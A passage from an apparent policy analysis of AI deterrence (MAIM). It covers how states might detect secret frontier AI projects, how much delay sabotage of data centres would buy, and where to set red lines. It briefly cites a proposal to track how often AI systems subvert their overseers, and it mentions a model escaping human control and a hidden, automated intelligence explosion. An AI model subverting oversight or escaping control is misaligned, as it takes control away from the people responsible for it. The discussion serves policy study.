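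0.4 × 0.87 × 0.993 × (0.8 × 100 − 10) − 0.6 × 0.5 × (10 + 20) ≈ 15.

The value would rise to about 24 if no harmless site trained models and fall to about 6 if all of them did, in which case the government would do better to ignore the alarm. These figures assume the meter is already in place. Negotiating access after a suspicion arises could take longer than the run, so states would have to agree on meters before they suspected any particular site.

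## Judging from outside how capable a model has become

A power meter may show that a site is training a model, and a chip count shows how fast the work could go, but neither shows how capable the model is. Two developers can use the same amount of computation and end up with very different models, because the result also depends on their algorithms, data and post-training. Physical signs therefore lose value late in a project, when the model is still improving but the building and its chips no longer change.

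### The surprise at DeepSeek-R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on standard tests. A week later Nvidia's shares fell 18%, cutting the company's market value by $589 billion, according to Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*.

The hardware behind R1 would have been hard to spot. DeepSeek pretrained the underlying model, V3, on 2,048 H800 chips in about 55 days. Epoch AI estimates that this took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the 5 × 10^26 FLOP in the earlier example run. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, the cluster would have drawn about 2.7 MW, well below the roughly 10 MW at which outsiders could expect to find most sites. The reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 was smaller still. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*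 reports DeepSeek's later statement that this stage used 512 chips and cost $294,000. At $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for 12 days of training on those chips.

Outsiders found DeepSeek's costs hard to estimate even when they had the finished models. DeepSeek's first paper on R1 gave no figures for cost or hardware, according to heise online's *Deepseek-R1*. Epoch AI estimated a cost of about $1 million from the published method, more than three times the figure DeepSeek later disclosed. For V3, outside estimates ranged from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million, while DeepSeek's figure was about $6 million. The high estimates may include hardware and experiments that DeepSeek left out.

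There were public signs of DeepSeek's progress before it released R1. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek developed most of R1's ingredients during 2024 and described several of them in papers. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* adds that Chinese media had profiled the company and its pursuit of AGI as early as 2023, and that some Pentagon employees reportedly used its chatbot in autumn 2024. Senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations still said they were surprised. The Cipher Brief infers that the intelligence agencies had not followed up their early research, but this is partly a guess because much of their work is classified.

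In *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, Fist (2025) told a congressional committee that the government lacked people who could interpret what DeepSeek had published. He recommended a team with experience building frontier models to try to predict the capabilities of unreleased foreign models from research papers, code and indirect signs.

Fist also thought the shock was exaggerated, because DeepSeek's best work was comparable to American models from about eight months earlier. The Hoover Institution counts a new capability as a strategic surprise if decision makers do not expect it and it alters the balance of power. R1 met only the first condition. But the same lack of visibility could hide a model that was ahead of everyone else's, and its rivals would then have no eight-month lead.

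### Why GPT-5 broke the trend

Outsiders who extrapolated from compute would have misjudged GPT-5, even though it came from one of the most closely watched AI companies. Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Instead, it probably used less compute than GPT-4.5.

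Epoch AI attributes the reversal to pressures inside OpenAI, which satellite images would not have shown. Applying the new post-training methods to a very large model would have taken more experiments and data than the company had time for. Rivals were beating it at coding, so it improved a smaller model as far as it could.

Compute still mattered, though. The estimate covers only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more computation in total once experiments are included. It also expected OpenAI to return to larger runs, which fits what the company has since said about Astra. An outsider who followed the company's whole computing budget would have been less misled than one who looked for its largest run, but a budget does not show in which month a good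 model will arrive.

### Four problems with watching a rival's progress

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires states to follow each other's progress far better than they can. He says tracking is hard because the proxies for progress are poor, AI advances quickly, development is dispersed, and espionage itself provokes rivals.

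Arnold thinks analysts rely too heavily on compute, chips and data centres, when new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data could matter as much. His main example of an advance they missed is R1. He also imagines a false alarm in which the United States sees China stockpiling chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a national cloud service.

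The best evidence against him comes from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which examines whether a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute can catch up by being clever. Better algorithms probably aren't enough, because the richer company can also afford more experiments and better-paid researchers. Each developer can copy the other's published ideas. Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, helps the poorer developer most, but Epoch AI guesses that it reduces the compute needed severalfold, not tenfold.

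That makes compute a reasonable guide to which developers can compete at the frontier, but a poor guide to how capable any one model is. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP and guesses that o1 took ten times as much, yet the two had similar scores. If a rival could match the result of the earlier example run with a tenth of the compute, 100,000 H100s would need about two weeks instead of 145 days. But R1 came after o1, so the saving may be available only to a developer that follows someone else.

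Arnold fears that a laboratory could make a breakthrough and use it before its rivals understood what had happened. Hendrycks has claimed that fully automated AI research by thousands of AIs would "likely take months and be discernible", in a post quoted in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Hendrycks and Khoja later wrote that, according to most projections, such research would take months to years to lead to superintelligence.

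They may well be right about the duration, although they are forecasting something nobody has seen. Outsiders still might not notice, because the work is mostly inference and can pass for serving customers. MIRI adds that AI speeds up research gradually, so a state could advance in steps too small for any one to justify an attack. A company can keep handing more of its research to AI agents, with no particular day on which the research becomes automated.

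MIRI also points out that developers can't predict how good their next model will be at a given task, such as finding flaws in software. New post-training or better tools can also improve a model after its developers have tested it. A foreign intelligence agency that stole a developer's forecasts would get the same errors.

The dispersal problem is easier to answer, at least for now. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, many with several sites, and doubts that intelligence agencies can follow them all. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. This limits where a record-breaking run could happen, but useful ideas could still come from elsewhere, and V3 was trained on a small cluster.

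Arnold expects China to find it easier to judge its rival's progress, because American companies guard their secrets badly and Chinese ones are hard to infiltrate. Chinese developers do publish many of their models, which lets outsiders test them directly. But Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China also operates unreleased models, so the published ones may understate what it can do. If frontier AI comes to need less hardware, Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on the AI inspectors they propose. Arnold objects that such tools do not exist and might come too late.

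Espionage creates a different difficulty. A spy who can see how far a project has got can often see how to copy it, so the target may mistake monitoring for theft, and a botched mission could cause a crisis. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that agencies will spy on rival AI projects anyway, and that poor visibility is a danger of a race to superintelligence with or without MAIM. This is a fair defence of MAIM, but it doesn't make a government's ambiguous evidence any clearer.

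Their remedy is agreed transparency, backed by the threat of sabotage. MIRI considers this circular because the threat is supposed to secure inspections, but a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Arms control negotiations have faced a similar problem. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspectors could have helped distinguish underground tests from earthquakes, but they could also have spied. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

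### Signs that remain late in a project

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends feeding many kinds of signals into several statistical models and having human analysts adjust the results. The signals include compute spending, hiring plans, test results and the mood in technical communities. Internal use deserves particular attention because, as Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, the companies that build the most advanced systems will deploy them internally first.

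| Late sign | Why a dangerous project might produce it | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Staff movements | Leading researchers stop publishing or join an unnamed team | A new product, or a reorganisation |
| Leaks | Employees see what the model can do and talk | Hype, rumour or a planted story |
| Internal use of chips | AI agents doing research keep the chips busy | Ordinary experiments |
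| Published capability reports | Tests show a sudden jump in research or hacking ability | The developer is exaggerating |
| Effects in the world | Discoveries, cyberattacks or profits that known models don't explain | Skilled people using a public model well |

A company's use of chips is hard to interpret. In principle, an outsider could estimate how many chips are serving customers and ask what the rest are for. That requires knowing how much computation each model needs and how many people use it. Even then, ordinary experiments could account for much of the remainder.

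Reports from the developers could provide much more direct evidence. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track how their researchers spend their time, how much of their research spending goes to capital, and how often AI systems subvert the people overseeing them. A rising capital share could mean that computers are replacing staff. A secret project would not publish these figures, but it would also be a sign if a company that had regularly reported them stopped.

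Governments may undervalue this sort of evidence because it isn't secret. Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee reviewed classified reports from the first weeks of the Covid-19 outbreak and found that the most useful early warnings had come from public reporting, diplomatic cables and medical experts, according to Fortune (2023). DeepSeek's papers were also useful public evidence, but a state laboratory that never published would leave much less to read.

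### How long automated research could stay secret

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an informal essay, considers it somewhat unlikely but plausible that a company could automate its research and keep this secret. It might do so to avoid theft, a panicked government or a faster race with its competitors. The company would also need fewer people, so fewer employees could leak the secret just as it became important. A small group of scientists could direct thousands of AI workers that never leave the building, and the company could store all of these workers' messages and erase their memories.

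The essay concedes several obstacles. Training might depend on customer feedback, foreign spies might find out, and the company would have to raise perhaps $10 billion to $100 billion while hiding its best product. A government could provide the money, or the company could keep selling a weaker model. Most of the data centres would already be built.

The risk of exposure adds up over time. If the chance of a convincing leak were 20% each month, it would be 36% over two months and 74% over six. If using AI workers cut the monthly chance to 5%, the six-month figure would be only 26%. These rates are invented, but they show why Hendrycks's "months" might not be long enough. A leak in the sixth month would also leave little time to check it.

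An employee who announced that AI was now doing the research would sound like any other enthusiast, so outsiders would need a way to check the claim. Readers of the essay suggested that a whistleblower would need logs, the model's own research or a large volume of internal correspondence. One reader pointed out that a company could protect itself by constantly arranging false leaks, so that nobody would believe a true one.

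A developer that already has the chips could therefore probably maintain secrecy for a few months, but doing so for several years would be much harder because new data centres, fundraising and departing staff would each leave traces.

### Combining the signs

Bayes' rule gives the effect of new evidence on a probability. It is easiest to use with odds. The new odds that the project is real equal the old odds multiplied by how many times more likely the sign is at a real project than at a harmless one.

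Take one of the 20 data centres in the earlier example, with a 5% chance of housing the secret project, or odds of 1 to 19. Suppose its leading researchers stop publishing, and that this happens at 40% of real projects and 5% of harmless sites. The sign is eight times likelier if the project is real, so the odds become 8 to 19 and the probability is

8 / (8 + 19) ≈ 30%.

That is roughly the break-even point for an attack in the first example. Now suppose the site's chips are busier than its customers can explain, and that this sign is independent of the other and equally informative. The odds become 64 to 19, and the probability is

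64 / (64 + 19) ≈ 77%.

Two modest pieces of evidence have turned a long shot into a likely threat. The result depends heavily on their being independent and honest.

| Situation | First sign multiplies odds by | Second sign multiplies odds by | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent signs | 8 | 8 | 77% |
| Signs that often share a harmless cause | 8 | 2 | 46% |
| Second report repeats the first | 8 | 1 | 30% |
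| Someone plants false signs | 2 | 2 | 17% |

The second row could describe a company preparing an unannounced product. Its researchers would stop publishing and its chips would be busy for the same commercial reason. If a harmless site that showed the first sign had a 20% chance of showing the second, instead of 5%, the second sign would be much weaker evidence. In the third row, two allied agencies have unknowingly heard from the same informant, so the second report adds no evidence.

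The last row shows the result if false signs appeared at 20% of harmless sites. A company might spread them to impress investors, or a third country to provoke an attack. Conversely, Arnold expects a state to understate its progress to avoid sabotage. If concealment cut the share of real projects that show a sign from 40% to 10%, the absence of a sign would lower the probability only from 5% to 4.7%.

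Even an honest analyst can go wrong by counting the signs that appeared and forgetting the ones that didn't. Suppose the government watches each site for ten independent signs like those above. By chance, one or two of the 19 harmless sites will show at least two of them. If a site shows exactly two, the eight missing signs are evidence that it is harmless. Counting them lowers the probability that it isn't harmless from 77% to about 8%.

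The 5% starting point also assumed that one of the 20 sites definitely housed a secret project. If there were only a 10% chance that the project existed, each site would start at 0.5%, and two independent signs at one site would raise its probability to 24%. Nobody has a record of past secret superintelligence projects that could be used to calculate any of these rates, so two competent analysts could look at the same signs and disagree about whether the threat was probable.

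## How much delay an attack would buy at each stage

Even a government that was certain about a site would need to know how long an attack would delay the project. The delay depends on what the attack destroys and how soon the owner can replace it. Replacement time is usually harder to estimate than the damage.

Take the earlier example of a 145-day run on 100,000 H100s. Suppose an attack destroys a share f of the chips when the run has R days left, the owner needs T days to replace them, and the other chips keep working. If a recent checkpoint survives, the delay is the smaller of

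f × T and R × f / (1 − f).

The left-hand expression applies if the replacements arrive before the slowed run finishes, and the right-hand one if they don't. If no chips survive, the delay is T. The owner also loses any work done since the last surviving checkpoint. The table includes this loss only in its last row.

| What happens to the example run | Time to restart or replace | Delay |
|---|---|---|
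| Interrupted on day 100, chips unharmed | 3 days | 3 days |
| Half the chips destroyed on day 10 | 150 days | 75 days |
| Half the chips destroyed on day 100 | 150 days | 45 days |
| All chips destroyed on day 100, spare chips elsewhere | 30 days | 30 days |
| All chips destroyed on day 100, no spares | 150 days | 150 days |
| The same, and no checkpoint survives | 150 days | 250 days |

The 150 days is Epoch AI's working assumption for fitting out a building that already has its roof. An owner who also had to put up the building might need one to two years, while one who could take chips from a cloud business might need only weeks. The attacker would therefore have to know about the rival's spare capacity as well as the site.

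The last row probably overstates the delay, because methods improve while the owner rebuilds. If the compute needed for a given result falls to a third each year, a run that restarted on day 250 would need only about 68 days to match the original. It would finish on day 318 instead of day 145, a delay of 173 days.

### Before the chips are running

An attack on an unfinished site sets the owner back by roughly the construction time so far, or less if another site can take the chips. An early attack therefore causes little delay, and outsiders also know least about the site's purpose at that stage.

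Denying chips to the rival requires no attack. A project that could get only half as many chips would need 290 days to complete the example run, or would have to train a smaller model. But denial doesn't affect chips the rival already has, and smuggling weakens it. Denial also gives the rival a reason to build its own chip industry.

Denial can make a later attack more effective by lengthening T. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers* reports that Western sanctions stop Yandex from upgrading its AI machines. If Yandex lost these machines, it would have to train future models on Chinese infrastructure. A company that could order new chips freely would recover sooner from the same damage.

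### During training

Ordinary faults already force developers to save their work often. If saving takes c minutes, faults occur every M minutes on average, and the developer saves every t minutes, the share of time lost is about

c/t + t/(2M),

which is lowest when t = √(2cM). The earlier estimate for 100,000 chips was one fault every half hour. If saving took one minute, the developer would do best to save about every eight minutes. These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that a brief interruption would cost the run little more than the interruption itself.

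Interference that damages the model without stopping the run could cause a longer delay, because the developer would have to return to a checkpoint made before the damage began. If that checkpoint is three weeks old, the developer loses three weeks of training. MIRI expects developers to notice such interference well before training ends, because they track a model's performance closely during pretraining.

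The end of pretraining matters to an attacker, even though the model may still need months of work. By then, the saved weights contain the result of the longest computation, and the owner can post-train them on other chips. DeepSeek needed only 512 chips for the reinforcement learning that produced R1. A project that relied on much more reinforcement learning would need its large site for longer.

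### After the weights have been copied

Once training is over, destroying the site removes capacity to run the model, but any surviving copy preserves the model itself. If there are five copies and the attacker has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, it has only a 59% chance of finding them all. Even if it did, it could never be sure that none remained.

Capacity still matters, especially for automated research. In a scenario from Hendrycks and colleagues, an owner runs 10,000 copies of an AI researcher. If an attack destroyed 80% of the chips, the owner could still run 2,000. The loss would slow the research, but the owner could cut off paying customers and give their share of the surviving chips to the AI researchers.

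By then, the weights may also have reached other countries. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the United States could currently stop China from stealing a model, and such a theft would let China keep up even if its own industry fell behind. A commenter on their essay argues that theft is itself a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft helps if the fear is domination by one state, but a copy in another country makes matters worse if the fear is that the model will escape human control.

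### Chips, runs and sites compared

There is no public record of a government disrupting or destroying a frontier run, so the entries for those two options are rough judgements.

| | Denying chips | Disrupting a run | Destroying a site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely delay | Months to years, building up slowly | Hours to weeks each time | Weeks if the owner has spare chips, otherwise months to two years |
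| Reversibility | High: the supplier can resume sales | Fairly high: the owner can restart | Low: the owner must rebuild, and deaths are permanent |
| Likely retaliation | Trade restrictions | Similar sabotage, with some risk of worse | Military force, including attacks on the attacker's own data centres |
| Effect on a finished model | Limits growth in the number of copies the rival can run | Little or none | Cuts the number the rival can run until it replaces the chips |

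A covert disruption is less provocative than a missile strike, but it still risks escalation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. The target might also mistake a limited disruption for the start of a larger attack.

Reversibility matters most when the evidence is weak. If the project turns out to be harmless, a government can lift a ban on chip sales or apologise for an interruption of a few days. In the first attack example, such a short interruption would lower both C and F. It would also lower the benefit, since a few days' delay is worth very little unless the government has a plan for using the time.

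### The attacks on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

Iran's 2026 strikes in the Gulf provided the first good evidence of what happens when a state attacks large commercial data centres. On 1 March, after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran, Iranian drones struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates that belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Another strike damaged a site in Bahrain. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) quotes AWS as saying that the attacks damaged buildings, disrupted power and in some cases set off fire suppression that caused water damage.

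AWS divides each region into availability zones of one or more data centres, and the zones are meant to back each other up. Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026) reports that AWS began advising customers in Bahrain to move after the first zone was damaged in March. In April a second zone failed and the whole Bahrain region went offline.

The outages have been very long. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore access to Bahrain or to one of its three zones in the UAE, and that it was still working on the other two. Customers permanently lost any data they had kept only in Bahrain or in that UAE zone. AWS said it would give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

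Most customers were offline for much less time than the sites. Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* reports that most of those in the UAE restarted in other regions, either from backups or by copying data they could still reach. Similarly, the owner of a finished model would keep it if a copy of the weights existed elsewhere, but might otherwise lose it permanently.

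The attacks are weak evidence of how long a training run would be down. They hit general cloud sites whose many customers could each move a modest amount of work to another region. A frontier run needs tens of thousands of chips together, and the AWS site in Indiana that Anthropic uses has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors, according to figures reported by Help Net Security. Few owners have a spare site of that size, which suggests a longer delay. Two other differences suggest a shorter one. AWS was trying to make repairs in a region still under threat, and it had no single project important enough for a government to take chips from everyone else to restart it.

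The attacks also did not stop others from building. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that work on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf has generally continued, despite higher insurance costs. The UAE is considering spreading a planned 5 GW campus across the country, which would make its computing capacity harder to destroy in one attack. Iraq responded similarly to the raid on Osirak, though the UAE would be acting openly.

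### A closer test in Russia

In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit three Yandex data centres within four days. Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes disruption to banking, ride-hailing and the courts. Yandex had rehearsed losing one data centre but not three. Most experts expected repairs to take months, if not years.

This case is closer to an attack on a training run, because two of the sites housed the three supercomputers that Yandex uses to train AI models. Tom's Hardware judged from the fire at the first site that the machines there were unlikely to have survived. On 26 October Yandex announced that all three were unharmed and that it had moved them, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). Yandex has an obvious interest in saying so. If the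 claim is true, outside observers greatly overestimated the loss to Russian AI.

Yandex restored the main functions of all its services by 29 October, three weeks after the first strike, and said it would move to a more distributed network, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026). The supercomputers took longer. They were still offline on 26 October, and CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026) gave no date for their return. So the attacks interrupted the supercomputers' work for at least two weeks, even if they destroyed none of the machines.

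Yandex's three supercomputers are tiny by frontier standards. Their combined score of about 50 petaflops on a standard speed test implies a few thousand A100s, or very roughly 1,000 H100-equivalents. The example run would take about 40 years on them. The machines don't depend on one another, as Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026) notes, so Yandex could put each one wherever it found room. An owner of 100,000 H100s would have to find 130 MW of power elsewhere, and the cooling to match, before moving them would help.

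### Whether delay is enough

MIRI's governance team argues that sabotage usually delays a project and seldom stops the rival from getting what it wants. Besides checkpoints, its essay cites Stuxnet, which may have affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI hardware is more varied and has many operators, so MIRI expects defenders to notice an attack and contain it before it spreads to most of their chips. In the tabletop exercises the essay's author had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects. This slowed both sides but never stopped either, though the author acknowledges that the sample is small. The results of such exercises also depend on the designers' assumptions about how well sabotage works.

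If sabotage would delay a project by only a few months, the threat of it may be too weak to deter anyone. A state that expects to dominate the world, or to be dominated, will accept that delay. To deter it, a rival would have to threaten damage beyond the AI project, which is more likely to lead to war. However, MIRI acknowledges that cautious leaders might give up a project if they thought it very likely to fail.

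Wildeford and Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, similarly argue that owners can rebuild data centres, move training elsewhere or spread it over several sites. A government that doubts its attack will work and fears the response may not attack, in which case its threat fails even if the attack would have succeeded.

Critics reply that denial is too high a standard. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a later essay that sets out both sides, Delaney counts a six-month delay to American AI as success for China. He guesses that there is a 70% chance China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence, a 60% chance that China then attacks and causes such a delay, and a 60% chance that the United States then backs down. The first two guesses imply a 42% chance of the delay. All three imply about a 25% chance that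 the delay happens and the United States then backs down, though Delaney describes this figure as the chance of the delay itself.

Delaney notes that if the owner responds by hardening its sites or spreading them out, this takes time and money, which gives the attacker time to catch up. The attacker may also claim to have tampered with the model. Even if the claim is false, the owner's government may hesitate to trust the model with military work.

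Repeated attacks could add up to a long delay. Suppose each one costs the rival five months, and after each one the attacker has a 70% chance of finding the rebuilt project and attacking again. The expected total is

5 / (1 − 0.7) ≈ 17 months.

If the chance of finding the project again is 50%, the total delay falls to 10 months. Even that may be optimistic, because the rival will probably hide the project better each time. If each attack also has a 5% chance of starting a major war, the 17-month campaign has about a 15% chance of starting one.

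*Against racing to AGI* gives another reason to expect any delay to be temporary. Progress in algorithms and chips does not depend on large data centres, so it will continue while attacks hold back the biggest runs. Eventually a developer will be able to pass today's frontier without a large site. The paper still argues that slowing the most advanced projects would be valuable, because researchers could use the time to learn how to control advanced systems and governments could prepare for them.

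The delay might also leave time for a deal. Delaney thinks an attacker would probably start with milder measures, leaving room to negotiate before a war, and that a state frightened enough to attack might accept limits on its own AI in return. If the attacker kept racing while sabotaging its rival, the rival would have strong reason to escalate. The nuclear record is only modestly encouraging. After the strikes on Iran in June 2025, the Pentagon publicly put the setback at one to two years, while American intelligence estimates of the time Iran would need to build a bomb implied a delay of about six months. There was still no settlement in November 2026.

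The value of delay therefore depends on what a government would use it for. Six months could be very useful to a government that had a treaty ready to sign or was six months from finishing its own defences, but would mostly postpone the decision for one that only hoped its situation would improve.

### Could an advanced project defend itself?

Some fear that a project will eventually become too well defended to attack. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that a developer could use large numbers of AIs to find and fix flaws in its software, while better surveillance and physical security made sabotage harder. Milder methods would then no longer work, leaving a rival with only open force.

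A state with weak hackers could lose its covert options years before a stronger one, and turn to missiles while the stronger state could still use covert sabotage. Sabotage also stops being a practical option once defences keep the damage too small to matter, even if they don't stop every attack.

A forecast of this kind gives a government a strong reason to act early. In the first attack example, waiting could still be best when it lowered the attack's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.6. If the government expects the chance to fall below about 0.47, it does better to attack at once, although it thinks the project is probably harmless. This holds even if it is sure the project won't finish during the wait.

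There are reasons to doubt such a forecast. Self-repairing software does not protect buildings, power lines or cooling towers, and AI cannot quickly move a site that draws hundreds of megawatts. *Against racing to AGI* observes that cyberattacks have rarely had very large effects, even in wars between states skilled at them. If covert sabotage was never likely to achieve much, losing that option changes less than the argument assumes. Barak's "zone of immunity" was a similar forecast about Iran, but American bombers struck Fordow more than a decade after his deadline.

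Governments can also influence how quickly the opportunity to attack disappears. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States hardens its AI sites, hides its progress and commits itself to massive retaliation. They call it risky but not obviously riskier than sabotage without agreed limits. But China would have a reason to attack before the hardening was complete. The reply beneath their essay favours the opposite course, in which both states agree to keep their computing centralised and let each other see how much they have and what it is used for. Each could still disrupt the other's project later, so neither would need to do it now. The leading state would have to give up some of its own protection and trust that its rival was doing the same.

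## Where to set the trigger for intervention

A government that wants to deter a rival's AI project, or to stop it in time, has to decide beforehand what would trigger intervention. Analysts have suggested four triggers: a state gathering AI chips without declaring them, a training run passing a set amount of compute, a model acquiring dangerous capabilities, and AI systems taking over AI research from people. An earlier trigger leaves more time to respond, but many more harmless projects will set it off.

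### What a red line has to do

MIRI's essay on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line. The rival must be unable to reach the feared outcome without crossing it, the deterring state must be able to monitor it, and both must understand where it is. The other four concern the threat. The deterring state must be able and willing to carry it out, the damage must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival's leaders must respond to incentives.

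MIRI uses the example of Taiwan. The United States does not say exactly how it would respond to a Chinese invasion, but everyone would recognise one. With AI, a government could have a firm policy and still not know whether its rival had crossed the line.

A trigger for an attack must also avoid catching too many harmless projects. In the first attack example, an attack broke even when the project had a 30% chance of being real. If a trigger catches one dangerous project and two harmless ones, and the government can't tell them apart, each has a 33% chance of being dangerous, which is just above that break-even point. With three harmless projects, the chance falls to 25%, which is below it. A trigger that catches three or more harmless projects can still be a good reason to ask questions.

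### Undeclared concentrations of chips

MIRI wants the earliest line, drawn around advanced chip factories or the concentration of chips in data centres, to prevent advanced AI from being developed at all. It argues that outsiders could monitor such a line, and that a state enforcing it could deny the rival what it wants, whereas sabotage late in a project would probably only cause delay. MIRI accepts that such an early line would postpone some of the benefits of AI.

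Before MAIM, Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, proposed using force to enforce such a limit. He wrote in TIME in 2023 that the members of an international moratorium should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre from the air. MIRI points out that this assumes outsiders can monitor AI progress at some point where stopping it would prevent smarter-than-human AI. Chips come closest to meeting that assumption, because outsiders can usually find a site that draws more than about 10 MW, and construction can give more than a year's warning.

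An undeclared site is weak evidence of danger if states haven't agreed to declare large sites. Suppose 10 of the 20 data centres in the earlier example are undeclared and one of those 10 houses the secret project. Each undeclared site then has a 10% chance of being the one that houses it. If states had agreed to declare their sites and only one harmless site remained undeclared alongside the secret one, the chance for each would be 50%. A declaration rule helps because it gives honest owners an easy way to avoid suspicion, but it doesn't help against a state that declares a site and lies about what happens there.

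A threat tied to an early trigger may also be hard to believe, because a rival might doubt that anyone would start a war over a half-built data centre. MIRI asks why, apart from export controls, states are not already making threats or committing sabotage to stop AI progress. One possible answer is that their leaders don't yet fear AI enough. Export controls are mild and reversible, which suggests that early triggers suit that kind of response better than bombing.

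### Runs above a compute limit

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. It would allow runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP only under supervision, and would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s.

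The limit on clusters makes the limit on runs enforceable. At the efficiency in the earlier example, 16 H100s would need

10^24 / (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 5 years

to reach the ban. A site with 100,000 H100s would get there in about seven hours, so inspectors who waited for a large site to pass 10^24 FLOP before they acted would have almost no warning.

These limits are low. Training DeepSeek's V3, which underlies a model that anyone can download, took about three times as much compute as the treaty would allow. The treaty does not distinguish harmless runs from dangerous ones, because its purpose is to halt progress towards superintelligence. A company could therefore break it just by building a better chatbot.

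A government without a treaty would need a much higher limit if it wanted to leave ordinary commercial models alone, and it would then have less time to act. The 145-day run in the earlier example would pass 10^26 FLOP on day 29, with 116 days left. It would pass 4 × 10^26 FLOP on day 116, with 29 days left, one day less than the government needed to check its evidence and decide. An outsider would also have to estimate those dates from the number of chips and the start date. If its estimate of computing power was off by up to a factor of 1.4, the run could pass the lower limit anywhere from day 21 to day 41.

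Any fixed limit also becomes outdated. If the compute needed for a given result keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would have to drop to about 10^25 after two years to stop equally capable models. Each reduction would apply to more companies. If the limit is published, a rival also knows exactly how much compute it can use without provoking a response, and a developer can produce a better model with less training compute than before, as happened with GPT-5. The treaty's separate limit on further training addresses part of this problem.

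### Dangerous capabilities

A third option is to base the trigger on what a model can do. According to MIRI, the appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* names highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research as critical capabilities. The appeal of this approach is that it would catch a small but dangerous model without being triggered by a huge but harmless one.

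Outsiders can't test a secret model, and even the developer may not know how capable it will become. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that nobody can count AI capability the way they count planes or missiles, and that existing tests are imprecise and often misleading. Two governments could therefore disagree about whether the same model had upset the balance of power.

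Capabilities also tend to improve together. MIRI notes that a model built to be the best at programming will probably also be better at AI research, whatever its developer intended. A trigger based on autonomous research would have to cover such models, so it would also apply to the leading commercial developers. A rival that treated dangerous hacking abilities as grounds for attack would have had grounds to bomb OpenAI in August 2026 over Astra, a model the company was about to sell to the public.

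This trigger also comes late, because by the time anyone can demonstrate the capability, the weights exist and the owner may have copied them. A government with a source inside the project might learn the results of tests on an unfinished version, but it would then depend on that one source.

### Automated AI research

Hendrycks would set the trigger at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, which he considers the most credible path to superintelligence. In the post that MIRI quotes, he expects a rival to have months to notice and sabotage the process. The main advantage of his proposal is that states could keep training and selling powerful models. Few projects would reach that threshold by accident, and those that did would be close to what people fear.

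A trigger can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an opinion piece in favour of MAIM, therefore argues that the United States should make clear which rival projects it would find unacceptable.

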